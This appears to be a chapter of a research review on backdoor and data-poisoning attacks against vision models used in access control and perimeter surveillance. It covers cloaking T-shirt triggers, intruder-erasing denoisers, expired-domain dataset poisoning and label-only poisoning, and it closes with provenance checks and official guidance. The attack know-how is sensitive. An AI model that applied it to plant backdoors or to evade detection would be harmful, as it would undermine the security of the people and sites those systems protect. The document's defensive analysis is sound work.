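| Car park entrance, dark to bright, 3 videos | 8 m | 2–3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basketball court, 3 videos | 10 m | more than 10 | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Crowded canteen in poor light, 2 videos | 4 m | a crowd | 100% | 100% | 100% |

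The remaining video shows people walking away from the camera. On ordinary test photographs, the poisoned YOLOv3 scored 86.1% on the usual measure of detection quality, compared with 86.2% for a clean one. The other two poisoned detectors scored slightly higher than their clean versions. Even the score for the class "person" changed by less than one percentage point, so a buyer who tested that class separately would have seen nothing wrong.

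Crowds made no visible difference, nor did distance within the range tested, but light mattered more. For the YOLO detectors, the attack worked least well in the indoor videos, where the wearer sat close to the camera in poor light and, in two of the three videos, turned around. Adding the 50 extra images raised the average share of frames in which YOLOv3 missed the wearer from 85.9% to 97.9%, and in one basketball video from 58% to 100%. An attacker who has never seen the site may not know which conditions to photograph. A fence camera often has to detect people much more than 10 metres away, where the bear would cover only a few pixels, and none of the videos covers such distances.

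The viewing angle matters because the bear has to be visible. In the video of people walking away, only the plain blue back of the shirt was visible, and YOLO and the other detectors missed the wearer in just 5 of 661 frames. Ma and colleagues write that the detectors also found the wearer in other videos whenever a turn hid the bear. Yet they report a cloaking rate of 100% for two detectors in the video where the camera starts behind the wearer, so they seem to have left out the frames in which the bear was hidden. If so, the table covers only frames where the trigger is visible, and the rate over an intruder's whole visit would be lower.

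The same shirt in other colours did not hide its wearer. Five students stood in a row, one in blue and four in other colours, and swapped shirts between images. The detector missed whoever wore the blue shirt and found the other four, although two of the colours had not appeared in training. Changing the picture on the shirt prevented missed detections less reliably than changing the colour. Three blue shirts with other pictures hid their wearers in 0%, 0.4% and 14.5% of frames. Ma and colleagues attribute the 14.5% to their training images, which included bears on shirts of other colours but no other pictures on blue shirts.

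A shop-bought trigger has a disadvantage for the attacker, since the detector will also miss anyone else who walks past the fence in the same shirt.

*Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) had already described the same videos and four detectors, with identical averages for the YOLO models indoors and outdoors, so the 2025 paper is not an independent repetition. In the 2022 version, the attacker is an outside contractor who trains the model. According to the 2025 version, poisoned data was enough for three of the detectors. *Dangerous Cloak* also compares the shirt with printed adversarial patterns, which need no tampering with the model. Those patterns had hidden people from an older detector, YOLOv2, in 17% to 64% of cases, but in different tests.

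### Poisoned data alone, or control of the training

The fourth detector, Faster R-CNN, largely resisted the same poisoned images. It missed the wearer in 14.3% of frames on average, a figure raised mostly by two of the three videos from the car park entrance, where the rates were 89% and 81%. The average in the other 14 videos was about 4%. The dim light at the entrance can't fully explain the two high rates, because the rate in the third video there was 5%.

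Ma and colleagues then kept the same poisoned images but let the attacker control the training, which allowed two changes that a supplier of photographs could not have made. They added a term to the loss that made the network's internal representation of the shirt's wearer resemble that of a plain grey block. They also changed the sampling so that regions containing the wearer always served as examples of background. The average rate rose to 94.0%, and the detector's score on ordinary photographs stayed at 79.8%.

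A backdoor in a downloaded detector can also survive further training. Ma and colleagues retrained the poisoned CenterNet on clean photographs to recognize elephants and stop signs as well. The backdoor's average success rate fell from 99.0% to 78.5%. It remained 100% in the four videos where the wearer stayed within about two metres of the camera, but averaged 71% in the other twelve and was 53% in one outdoor video. Retraining therefore weakened the backdoor most at the longer distances that matter for a fence.

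A newer comparison casts doubt on how reliably missing boxes work as an attack, even against one-stage detectors. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tried to make detectors miss any object carrying a small blue square. They used everyday photographs and pictures of traffic signs, then tested the sign detectors on photographs of real signs with the square attached. The last column shows their own method, which requires the attacker to control the training.

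| Detector | Boxes deleted, everyday objects | Boxes deleted, traffic signs | Boxes deleted, real signs with a real square | *BadDet+*, real signs with a real square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS (one-stage) | 35.1% | 59.0% | 14.5% | 59.6% |
| YOLOv5 (one-stage) | not tested | 65.1% | 35.5% | 65.6% |
| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 39.7% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 62.0% |
| DINO (transformer) | 97.4% | 94.4% | 70.3% | 85.2% |

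The number of stages explains only part of this pattern, because FCOS has one stage and still resisted fairly well. The trigger probably matters too. The square was at most 24 pixels wide, whereas a T-shirt covers most of a person's upper body. Ma and colleagues also had to hide only people, not every kind of object. Their high rates may therefore hold for large, distinctive clothing but not for a badge or a sticker.

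More poison did not solve the attacker's problem. When Dunnett and colleagues raised the poisoning rate, cloaking improved only slightly, or the detector became noticeably worse at its ordinary job. Their method instead adds a penalty for each predicted box that overlaps an object with the trigger:

−log[1 − σ(z − τ)]

In this formula, z is the detector's score for the object's true class, τ is a threshold, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score three units above the threshold gives a penalty of about 3.05, and a score three units below it gives about 0.05. The penalty therefore lowers the true class's score directly, rather than relying on missing boxes to have that effect.

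A backdoor that changes a person's reported class instead of hiding the person is also less useful to an intruder than it seems. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests of the original *BadDet* method on everyday objects, the detectors nearly always reported the false class, but in 45% to 76% of cases they also reported the true one. In such cases, an alarm that responds to the class "person" would still go off.

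### Removing the intruder from the picture

Cloaking an intruder from a detector leaves him visible on the video, where a guard may notice him. *Neural Invisibility Cloak* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an earlier step, the neural network that some newer surveillance cameras use to turn the sensor's noisy signal into a clear picture. If that network removes the intruder, the guard and the detector both receive a picture of an empty scene. The recording doesn't show him either if the camera doesn't keep the raw signal, as Zhu and colleagues assume.

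Such a network learns from pairs of noisy and clear pictures of the same scene. In a poisoned pair, the noisy picture includes a person in a cloak with a repeated pattern, and the clear picture shows the scene without the person. The network learns to paint over the pattern. The noisy picture doesn't show what is behind the person, so the network fills the space with plausible background based on the surroundings. Ordinary training left a blurred patch. To sharpen it, Zhu and colleagues trained a second network to tell real patches of background from invented ones, and trained the first to produce patches that the second would classify as real.

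The main attacker in the study is a vendor or contractor who controls the training, including the data and the loss, but can't alter the network's design or the camera's other software. A weaker attacker can only poison up to 10% of the training data. This attacker first trains a private copy of the network, with full control over the data and loss, and uses its output as the "clear" pictures in the poisoned pairs. At poisoning rates of 1% and 2%, the network detected the cloak but filled the space imperfectly, while rates of 5% and 10% gave more convincing results.

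When the attacker controlled the training, the attack worked very well in two test videos of a person walking in a real cloak. A recent YOLO detector found the person in 95% of the 960 frames before the network processed them and in none afterwards. Zhu and colleagues also showed still pictures to 89 people and asked them to mark every picture that contained a person. The participants found 91.5% of the cloaked figures in unaltered pictures, but only 26.8% after the network had removed them.

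A guard watching live video might do better, because movement can make a faint disturbance easier to notice. The network did not remove shadows or reflections. It also failed when the camera saw the inside of the cloak, or when only part of a leg was visible. The researchers trained it to remove simulated noise and did not install it in a commercial security camera. The cloak has to cover most of the body, which would make it conspicuous to anyone nearby. A variant that needs only a small patch worked on stop signs, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it on people.

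### From missed frames to a missed intruder

All these rates count frames, but a guard needs only one alarm. Suppose that a detector with a backdoor catches the intruder in 2% of frames, which is about the average for YOLOv3 in the T-shirt videos. If each frame were an independent chance, the probability of at least one detection in 100 frames would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. At 60 frames a second, 100 frames take less than two seconds. Over eight seconds, or 480 frames, the intruder would escape only about once in 16,000 attempts, and cloaking would be almost useless.

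The T-shirt videos show that a detector's misses are not independent from frame to frame. In 11 of the 16 videos filmed with the trigger in view, excluding the canteen, YOLOv3 missed the wearer 100% of the time, and each of those videos lasted at least eight seconds. The wearer's shirt, pose and lighting barely change in a sixtieth of a second, so a detector that misses him in one frame will probably miss him in the next. Detections tend to cluster at moments when he turns, steps into shadow or covers the bear with an arm.

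Counting separate situations is more realistic than counting frames. If a walk past the camera contains ten independent situations, each with a 2% chance of detection, the chance of at least one detection is 18%. If nothing relevant changes during the walk, the chance stays at 2%. Neither paper on the T-shirt measures how many independent situations a typical crossing contains, so the per-frame rates aren't enough to calculate the chance of an alarm.

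The chance of an alarm also depends on how many detections the system requires. Few operators would want an alarm after a single detection. A detector that wrongly reported a person in one frame out of 10,000 would, at 60 frames a second, cause a false alarm about every three minutes. Requiring several detections can avoid this, but it also makes an intruder less likely to set off the alarm. The table gives the chance of an alarm in 100 independent frames with a 2% chance of detection in each.

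| Alarm rule | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| Any one detection | 87% |
| Any three detections | 32% |
| Three detections in a row | 0.08% |

The last rule is less harmful than this suggests because detections cluster in time. If the intruder turns away for half a second and the detector finds him throughout, 30 consecutive frames contain a detection, and any of the three rules will raise an alarm. A system that analyses only two frames a second would detect him in only one frame during that time, and the two stricter rules would not raise an alarm.

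Tracking software can follow a person from frame to frame after one good detection, even if the detector then loses him, but the tracker may have its own backdoor. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) describes a tracker that loses its target after the trigger has appeared in only one or a few frames. The attack requires changing the training loss, so poisoned photographs alone would not produce it. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) extends this research to models that outline an object throughout a video.

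A second camera helps most if it sees the intruder from another side. The detectors found the T-shirt's wearer from behind in more than 99% of frames, so a camera facing the other way would probably catch someone with a bear only on the front. Two cameras on the same side with the same model would tend to fail together. Attackers may look for triggers that work from more directions, and *DETOUR* (2026) lists activation from several views of the trigger as an attribute of a practical attack. If the camera's own image processing removes the intruder, extra cameras of the same make may not help from any side.

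A different kind of sensor is less likely to share the weakness. A thermal camera records temperature, so the colours of a printed bear largely disappear. But thermal detectors can have backdoors too. Yin and colleagues built a trigger from a signboard and an electric heater for less than $5, and switched the effect on or off by changing the trigger's temperature with a remote control. By poisoning only the training data, they made the detector miss cars or report them as people, with average success rates above 96% at a road junction and in a car park. They did not test the attack on pedestrians. Ma and colleagues put the poisoning rate at around 20%, far higher than for the T-shirt.

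Thermal detectors can also fail without poisoning. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, had people carry a board fitted with small bulbs, which reduced a detector's average precision by 34% in recorded videos. A blank board of the same size reduced it by 15%, so partly covering the body accounted for a good part of the effect.

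Researchers have done similar work on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *Mirage* (2026) proposes a trigger made of 30 small mirrors on a frame about 40 centimetres across, which a pedestrian could wear as a backpack. The mirrors would have no effect on an ordinary camera whose detector had learned to ignore people in blue shirts.

An intruder who wants to defeat both a camera and another sensor needs two backdoors and has to present both triggers at once. Suppose the camera system has an 18% chance of raising an alarm and a vibration sensor on the fence has an independent 90% chance. The chance that at least one raises an alarm is 1 − 0.82 × 0.10, or about 92%. Nearly all of that comes from the vibration sensor, which the trigger on the intruder's shirt does not affect.

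## What has been observed in real datasets, models and incidents

In all the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poison into the data themselves. An outsider would first have to get false examples into a dataset that somebody else uses for training. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that this was cheap to do for ten large public datasets.

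### Pictures that change after the list is made

Many large datasets are only lists that pair the web address of each picture with a caption or a person's name. The publishers don't distribute the pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so anyone who wants the dataset has to download each picture from its address, perhaps years later. Whoever controls the address by then decides which picture arrives, while the caption or name stays the same because it is part of the list.

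An attacker can take control of an address by buying its domain after the previous owner stops paying for it. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in the ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000. The table shows eight of the ten datasets. The shares in the fifth column are minimums, and the last column converts them into approximate numbers of pictures.

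| Dataset | Paired with | Pictures | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | names | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | names | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face (2015) | names | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| Conceptual Captions (2018) | captions | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | captions | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
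| LAION-400M (2021) | captions | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | captions | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | captions | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the pictures in any of the datasets for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 pictures. Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but new ones were exposed too. COYO-700M was released during the study, and on its release day an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures for $1,000. Its publishers had taken nearly a year to compile the list of pictures, and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

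The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker has bought the domains. To check whether people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the pictures listed on those domains, and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests there. They recorded more than 800 downloads in six months, and could have poisoned all of them. Even VGG Face, then seven years old, was downloaded at least three times a month. The researchers' server returned an error for every request, so nobody received a poisoned picture.

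"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a test of image replacement on a private copy of LAION-400M. The attacker can't change captions, so the test replaced images whose captions already suited the attack. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, changed the trained model's answer for a chosen image in 60% of cases. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter reject a harmless image as indecent, succeeded in more than 90% of cases. Both attacks were targeted poisoning without a trigger, so the results don't measure how well a backdoor would work.

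### From public lists to doors and fences

PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face list the web addresses of celebrity photographs, which a manufacturer could use to train the embedding model for a door's face recognition system. An attacker who bought the domains in some of those addresses could replace one celebrity's photographs with pictures of various people in green glasses. It wouldn't matter which celebrity the attacker chose, because in an all-to-one attack a stranger wearing the glasses matches an accomplice who enrolled in the same glasses.

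The number of pictures under one name is a bigger obstacle. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiment, the attack worked at a poisoning rate of 0.05% but not at 0.01%, and all the poisoned photographs carried one person's name. In VGG Face, 0.05% is 1,300 photographs. An attacker with $1,000 could control about 4,400, but they would be spread over many celebrities, and it is unlikely that any one would have 1,300. The manufacturer would also have to use this dataset and download it again after the purchase.

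The measurements are less relevant to perimeter surveillance, because a person detector learns from images with boxes drawn around people, while the ten datasets supply names or captions. A detector can still inherit a backdoor if its developer starts from a general vision model trained on captioned pictures, though the backdoor would have to survive the retraining.

Carlini and colleagues also studied datasets built from snapshots of Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before the snapshot stays in it permanently. The snapshot software processed articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English articles this way, not counting other obstacles such as account bans, but they made no edits themselves.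 The threat is mainly to language models, although some of the captioned datasets also list many pictures from Wikipedia.

According to a later revision of the paper, maintainers have added cryptographic hashes to six of the ten datasets, namely the two Conceptual datasets and four LAION collections. These hashes are file fingerprints that reveal whether a picture has changed. FaceScrub and PubFig already had them, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, Carlini and colleagues found only one that checked them. VGG Face still had no hashes, and neither did three large datasets released after the first version of the paper.

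### A search for real poisoning

This weakness had existed for years, so Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had exploited it. They looked for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images.

For Conceptual Captions, the researchers had the original image files to compare against. Among the domains that hosted more than ten images, one now belonged to a domain-name speculator and returned an advertisement for every image request. A stricter comparison of the files found two more candidates, but neither had changed owners. Their registrations had lapsed temporarily, and the sites had saved the same images in a new format.

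LAION-400M was harder to check because only the embeddings of the original pictures survived. By August 2022, nine months after the release, about 183 million of the 408 million pictures had changed enough to alter their embeddings noticeably. The researchers examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

The search would have found a careless attacker who bought a domain and replaced many pictures on it. It could easily have missed one who added a small trigger, because a picture with a small patch may have nearly the same embedding as the original. It also couldn't find anyone who hacked a website, or who owned the domain from the beginning and changed the pictures later. It covered only two datasets, and neither was a collection of faces.

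### Outside labellers and downloaded models

Jha and colleagues measured the success rates of label-only poisoning using labels they had changed themselves. Those rates can't be used to estimate how often an outside labelling firm, or one dishonest employee in it, would attempt such an attack.

Downloaded models are easier to study, because a researcher can examine the same file that a company would install. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 normally trained models from the internet, with no known poisoning. They used 20 kinds of planted backdoor as a guide to search for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in the same way, and found 315, or about 5.6 per model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

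Tao and colleagues call these weaknesses natural backdoors and consider them as dangerous as planted ones. An intruder who knows of either kind can use it, but has to search for a natural one, as with an adversarial patch, and accept whatever pattern the search finds.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The clearest example of an accidental trigger in a real dataset involves a birthday cake. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pictures they could still download. They then ranked the pictures by how isolated each one's embedding was from its neighbours, and looked through the most isolated ones by hand.

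Some of the pictures at the top were notices that an image was no longer available. Others were very similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption about "number icon" candles. The dataset contained 798 of these cake pictures, or about 0.03% of the total. They looked isolated despite being so common because the method compares each picture with a small random batch. On average, there is only about one cake picture for every three batches of 1,024, so a cake picture is usually compared with no others like it.

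The cakes resemble deliberate poison much more than the notices do, because they always have the same caption. Each notice appears with whatever caption the missing picture had, so the model can't learn to connect the notices with any one answer. There are also more than twice as many cakes as the 300 poisoned pairs that Carlini and Terzis needed to plant a backdoor through the same dataset.

Huang and colleagues tested their suspicion by searching two models for a small pattern that would act as a trigger, using a method adapted from *Neural Cleanse*. One model was their own, and the other was a public model that the developers of OpenCLIP, an open-source project, had trained on Conceptual 12M. When the researchers added the recovered patterns to ImageNet test pictures, the attack success rate was 92.4% on their own model and 98.9% on the public one.

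The researchers conclude that the repeated cakes have created an unintentional backdoor and that it has already reached a popular public model. The repeated cakes exist and both patterns work, but the link between the cakes and the patterns is less certain, because a search can find working patches in clean models too. Running the same search for patterns tied to captions that appear only once would help to settle this. If those patterns worked equally well, the cakes would be irrelevant. The researchers also counted the cakes in Conceptual Captions, whereas the public model was trained on a different and larger collection.

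### Ready-made physical triggers

A public dataset may also contain objects that can serve as triggers once somebody changes the labels. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, looked for such objects because photographing triggers is slow. Collecting about 3,000 photographs for the earlier test with ten volunteers had taken months. Large datasets contain many pictures in which two objects appear together, and relabelling some of them creates poisoned data in which a real object is the trigger. For example, labelling every picture of a table with a pencil on it as "chair" makes the pencil the trigger.

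The method represents a dataset as a network of points and lines. Each point is a kind of object, and the line between two points is weighted by the number of pictures that contain both. A good trigger has heavy lines to many other objects, which means it often appears alongside them. The program then selects a group of those objects that seldom appear with one another, because otherwise the model might link the false label to one of them instead of the trigger. One trigger it found in Open Images, a large public collection, was jeans, which appeared with scarves, skateboards, guitars, high heels and motorcycles in between 81 and 268 pictures each.

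Wenger and colleagues then relabelled such pictures from Open Images and ImageNet and trained models on them. They report that the resulting backdoors behaved like those made with photographs taken for the purpose. "Natural" in their work describes the pictures. Somebody still has to falsify the labels to create the backdoor, because the original labels would not train a model to classify a guitar as a motorcycle when the guitarist is wearing jeans.

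An attacker who uses FLIP has to calculate which labels to change. If a company sends its fence-camera pictures out for labelling, an annotator could instead pick something that many passers-by already carry, such as a red rucksack, and leave out the boxes around those people. This would need no calculation or new photographs, and the annotator could later wear a red rucksack to try to avoid detection. The system would also miss other people with red rucksacks, though, so the company might notice the fault.

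### Natural Trojans

IARPA, the U.S. intelligence community's research agency, met a similar problem in TrojAI, its programme to detect planted backdoors, which began in 2020. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), uses the name "natural Trojans" for weaknesses that a model develops on its own by learning a wrong shortcut from its training data, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. The programme's evaluators looked for possible natural Trojans and then probed them with patch attacks.

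By this definition, a door classifier that has learned to recognize Employee 17 by his green glasses has a natural Trojan, even though nobody tampered with the photographs or labels. Reese and colleagues write that natural Trojans make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from one that somebody has attacked.

An investigator who finds a working trigger in an installed system may be unable to tell whether anyone planted it. The company would still have good reason to replace the model, since the door opens for strangers in either case.

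### What a lack of reports means

None of these findings is a confirmed attack. The advertisements and birthday cakes got into the data by accident, and the backdoors in published experiments are demonstrations. Some people poison data on purpose without trying to break into anything. Artists, for example, can use Nightshade, a program that alters their pictures to spoil image generators trained on them without permission. They do this as a protest and want the damage to be noticed, whereas an intruder would want it to go unnoticed.

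Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. In a talk about the same work, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) contrasted some 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning with "almost no 'real' attacks". That field includes much more than poisoning.

How much this lack of reported incidents proves depends on how likely a successful attack is to be discovered. If a door system mistook an intruder for Employee 17, the log would show that Employee 17 had entered the server room. If anything went missing, the company would question that employee first, then perhaps suspect an ordinary recognition error. At a fence, an intruder cloaked from the detector would set off no alarm and leave no log entry. A guard who later saw him on the recording would see an ordinary missed detection. Nothing in either case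 would suggest checking training data from several years earlier.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that each time someone uses a backdoor, there is a 10% chance that the owner notices the intrusion, then a 20% chance that the investigation reaches the model and finds the cause, and then a 25% chance that the owner makes it public. The chance of a public report is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.005

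or one in 200. If intruders had used backdoors in 20 buildings, once each, the chance of no report at all would be 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. With 1,000 such buildings it would be 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. On these assumptions, silence is good evidence against widespread use and almost no evidence against a few attacks by careful people. The conclusion depends on the three percentages, which nobody has measured.

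There is also some evidence that criminals prefer to use expired domains for other purposes. Carlini and colleagues cite cases in which people bought them to spread malware, steal user data, take over email accounts or show advertisements. Some people therefore already know how to buy and exploit a trusted domain, but the search of the two datasets found none of them poisoning pictures. Malware and advertising make money quickly, whereas poisoned pictures may never reach a model that the attacker wants to fool.

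### How much access real attackers have

Wenger and colleagues cite a survey of people in industry that ranked backdoor-like attacks among the "most concerning" threats to computer vision models. The ranking doesn't show how many respondents had encountered a poisoned dataset, and researchers' warnings may have influenced it.

Some researchers think the threat is still underestimated. Reese and colleagues point out that developers now depend on public datasets and third-party models that no single organization can fully check. They call the threat real and strategic, and their summary supports this by noting that attackers can plant backdoors in many ways and that the backdoors stay inactive in normal tests. Its example, a poisoned network intrusion detector, is hypothetical. The opportunity for attacks and the damage they could do may be reason enough for a security agency to act, but the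 argument doesn't show how often such attacks have happened.

The opposite criticism is that research assumes attackers have too much access. Carlini and colleagues observe that a very large literature studies the consequences of modified training data while presuming that someone can modify it. They tested that assumption and found it reasonable for captioned pictures from the web. Many experiments on access control and perimeter surveillance assume more, such as control of the training process or of at least a quarter of the data, neither of which an attacker would get by buying a few expired domains.

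How realistic the threat is also depends on what the attacker wants. A burglar interested in one building would have to find out which model its door uses and which data the manufacturer trained it on, then wait for the next version to reach the site, so borrowing a badge would be quicker. A foreign intelligence service that wanted a way into every site with a popular brand of camera would have more reason to be patient, because one poisoned dataset could work against all of them. It might also be able to place someone at the supplier, which would give it the kind of access that the more demanding experiments assume.

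## Checks on where training data came from

Nobody can tell from a photograph alone who supplied it or whether its label has changed since it arrived. To know either, a company has to start a record on the day it receives the photograph. This record, called its provenance, covers where the photograph came from and who has handled or changed it since.

### Building the record

The record begins with an entry for each photograph that gives its source, the person who collected it and the date. Someone who supplies a false photograph can also supply a false entry, so an entry is not proof on its own, but the company can compare it with other evidence. If an entry places Employee 17 in front of the camera on a day when the leave record shows him as away, one of the two records is wrong.

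The company also computes a cryptographic hash of each file when it arrives. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long for the common SHA-256 function. The same file always gives the same hash, a change to one pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the hash is the same on the day of training, the file hasn't changed since it arrived. The company has to store the hashes where an attacker who replaces a photograph can't also replace its hash. Even then, the check can't detect anything that happened before the file arrived, so a photograph of a stranger in green glasses that was falsely labelled from the start will pass.

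The hash of an image file doesn't cover the label, because labels are usually in a separate file or in the name of the folder. To protect both, the company can make a list, called a manifest, with the hash, label and source of every photograph. The person responsible for the dataset signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Adding, removing or changing a line makes the signature invalid. A valid signature proves that somebody with the key approved exactly this list, but that person may not have looked at the photographs, and a trusted insider with the key can sign a poisoned list.

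Labels also change for legitimate reasons, so the company logs the old label, the new label, the time and the annotator's account for each change. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, an old entry that has been edited will no longer match the hash stored in the next entry. The log links a change to an account, which may not identify a person if annotators share passwords. Unlike the other measures, limiting write access can prevent tampering instead of just recording it. If three people can change the dataset instead of thirty, an attacker has fewer people to bribe and fewer passwords to steal, but any of the three can still poison it.

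Finally, the company stores the hash of the manifest together with the hash of the finished model. If a poisoned photograph is later discovered, the company can look up which models were trained on it. If a model malfunctions, the company can also work backwards using poison forensics, a technique NIST describes for tracing an attack on a system in use to particular training examples. The source record then shows who supplied them. When an outside firm does the training, however, the company has only the firm's word that the model came from that data. Repeating the training may not confirm this, because training involves random choices and two runs on the same data can produce different parameters.

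Every later addition to the data needs the same checks. NIST lists real poisoning attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In each case, attackers fed bad examples to a system that kept learning from new data after its release, so signing the original dataset would not have prevented the attack. A door system that retrains on pictures from its own camera is vulnerable in the same way.

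### Fifty photographs from a contractor

Suppose the company has signed a manifest of its 10,000 staff photographs. A contractor with access to the folder slips in the fifty pictures of people in green glasses, labelled "Employee 17". At training time, the folder contains fifty files whose hashes are not in the manifest. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends checking the data store's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the company should abort the run and audit the data. Comparing hashes would identify the fifty files without anyone having to look at the photographs.

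The checks are much less effective if the contractor's job was to supply photographs. The fifty then arrive as part of his ordinary delivery, and the company hashes them and adds them to the manifest, so every hash matches and the signature is valid. A count might still expose them, since Employee 17 would have 250 photographs and everyone else 200. But the contractor can avoid this by leaving out fifty genuine photographs of Employee 17.

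The source record narrows the search. If the contractor supplied 500 of the 10,050 photographs, including the fifty poisoned ones, someone who knows the staff and looks at 20 random photographs from the whole set has a slightly under 10% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Looking at 20 of the contractor's photographs instead raises the chance to about 88%. The company could also ask each employee to look through the photographs under their own name. Employee 17 would immediately notice fifty strangers, although he might not report them if he was the contractor's accomplice.

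A company that buys an embedding model can't do any of these checks, because it may never see the training photographs and wouldn't know the people in them.

### Fifty labels from an authorised annotator

A dishonest annotator can poison the training data by changing the labels on existing photographs. Suppose fifty of the 10,000 staff photographs show various employees in the same kind of red scarf, and an annotator with permission to correct labels changes all fifty to "Employee 17". There are still 10,000 files, and every image hash matches. The labels no longer match the signed manifest, but the company expects this after a round of corrections and will probably sign the new version.

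The log shows fifty changes from many different names to one name, all made from one account, which is good evidence of the attack. A program that counted changes by account and by new label would find this pattern quickly, but if nobody regularly checks the log, it will be useful only after a break-in. The company could also require a second person to approve each change. Neither measure works if the annotator enters the false labels when first labelling the photographs, because then there are no changes to log or approve.

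Independent double labelling can catch false labels even then. A second annotator names the person in every photograph without seeing the first label, and a third person settles the disagreements. If honest annotators get 2% of the faces wrong, their mistakes will cause about 400 disagreements over the 10,000 photographs. The fifty false labels will almost certainly cause fifty more, because the second annotator would agree with one only by misidentifying the face and happening to choose Employee 17 from all the wrong names. The third person can then correct all fifty without suspecting an attack.

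Double labelling a random tenth of the photographs would be much cheaper, but it would find only about five of the fifty false labels, mixed in with about 40 honest disagreements. Correcting those five would leave 45, which might still be enough for a backdoor. To find the rest, somebody would have to notice that all five came from the same annotator and named the same employee.

Comparing two annotators' labels for the same images also works for a fence camera. If one annotator leaves out the boxes around people in a certain shirt, a second would draw most of them, and the comparison would show that the first repeatedly missed people in that shirt.

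The second annotator should preferably work for a different firm, since two colleagues could agree on false answers in advance. Double labelling can't detect clean-label poisoning, such as photographs of Employee 17 himself in the green glasses, because both annotators will give the correct name.

For captioned pictures from the web, the NSA suggests a related check: trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. The check has to count independent sites rather than copies, or the birthday-cake pictures in Conceptual Captions would easily pass.

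### What the checks cost

Hashing is inexpensive because an ordinary computer can process 10,000 photographs in minutes. Labour is a larger expense, since double labelling roughly doubles the labelling bill and somebody also has to settle the disagreements and read the logs.

Hash checks also reject files that nobody has tampered with. If a website saves a photograph at a smaller size or in a newer format, its bytes and hash change, even though a person may see no difference. This matters most for datasets that list web addresses. Based on the changes that Carlini and colleagues found in LAION-400M, anyone who had enforced hashes from its release date would have lost at least 45% of the pictures within nine months, probably almost all for harmless reasons. This may help explain why so few of the popular download scripts for face datasets check the hashes that publishers provide.

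A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar values, so a resized copy can still pass. But a picture with a small trigger patch in one corner is also similar to the original, so a test loose enough to accept every resized copy may accept it too.

This problem is easier to manage inside a company, because the company does the resizing itself. NSA advises storing each permanently resized, cropped or flipped image as a new entry, with a note of the change. If the company also keeps the original, and its software always gives the same output for the same input, it can repeat the resizing later and compare the new image's hash with the stored one's.

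A company may have to delete an employee's photographs when he leaves, so it can't always keep all its training data. It can keep the photographs' hashes and labels in the log, but an investigator could then no longer check the photographs for a trigger.

### What official guidance asks for

The US cybersecurity agency CISA announced the joint guidance in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (May 2025) and recommended it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance covers most of the record described above, including source tracking, hashes, an append-only ledger and a signature on every revision by the person who made it. Under the guidance, dataset publishers should attach a hash to each item, and users should discard anything that fails the hash check.

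For models trained elsewhere, the NSA suggests asking the supplier to certify that its training data contained nothing known to be compromised. This is a weak assurance, because a supplier can give it truthfully even if its data contains an undiscovered backdoor.

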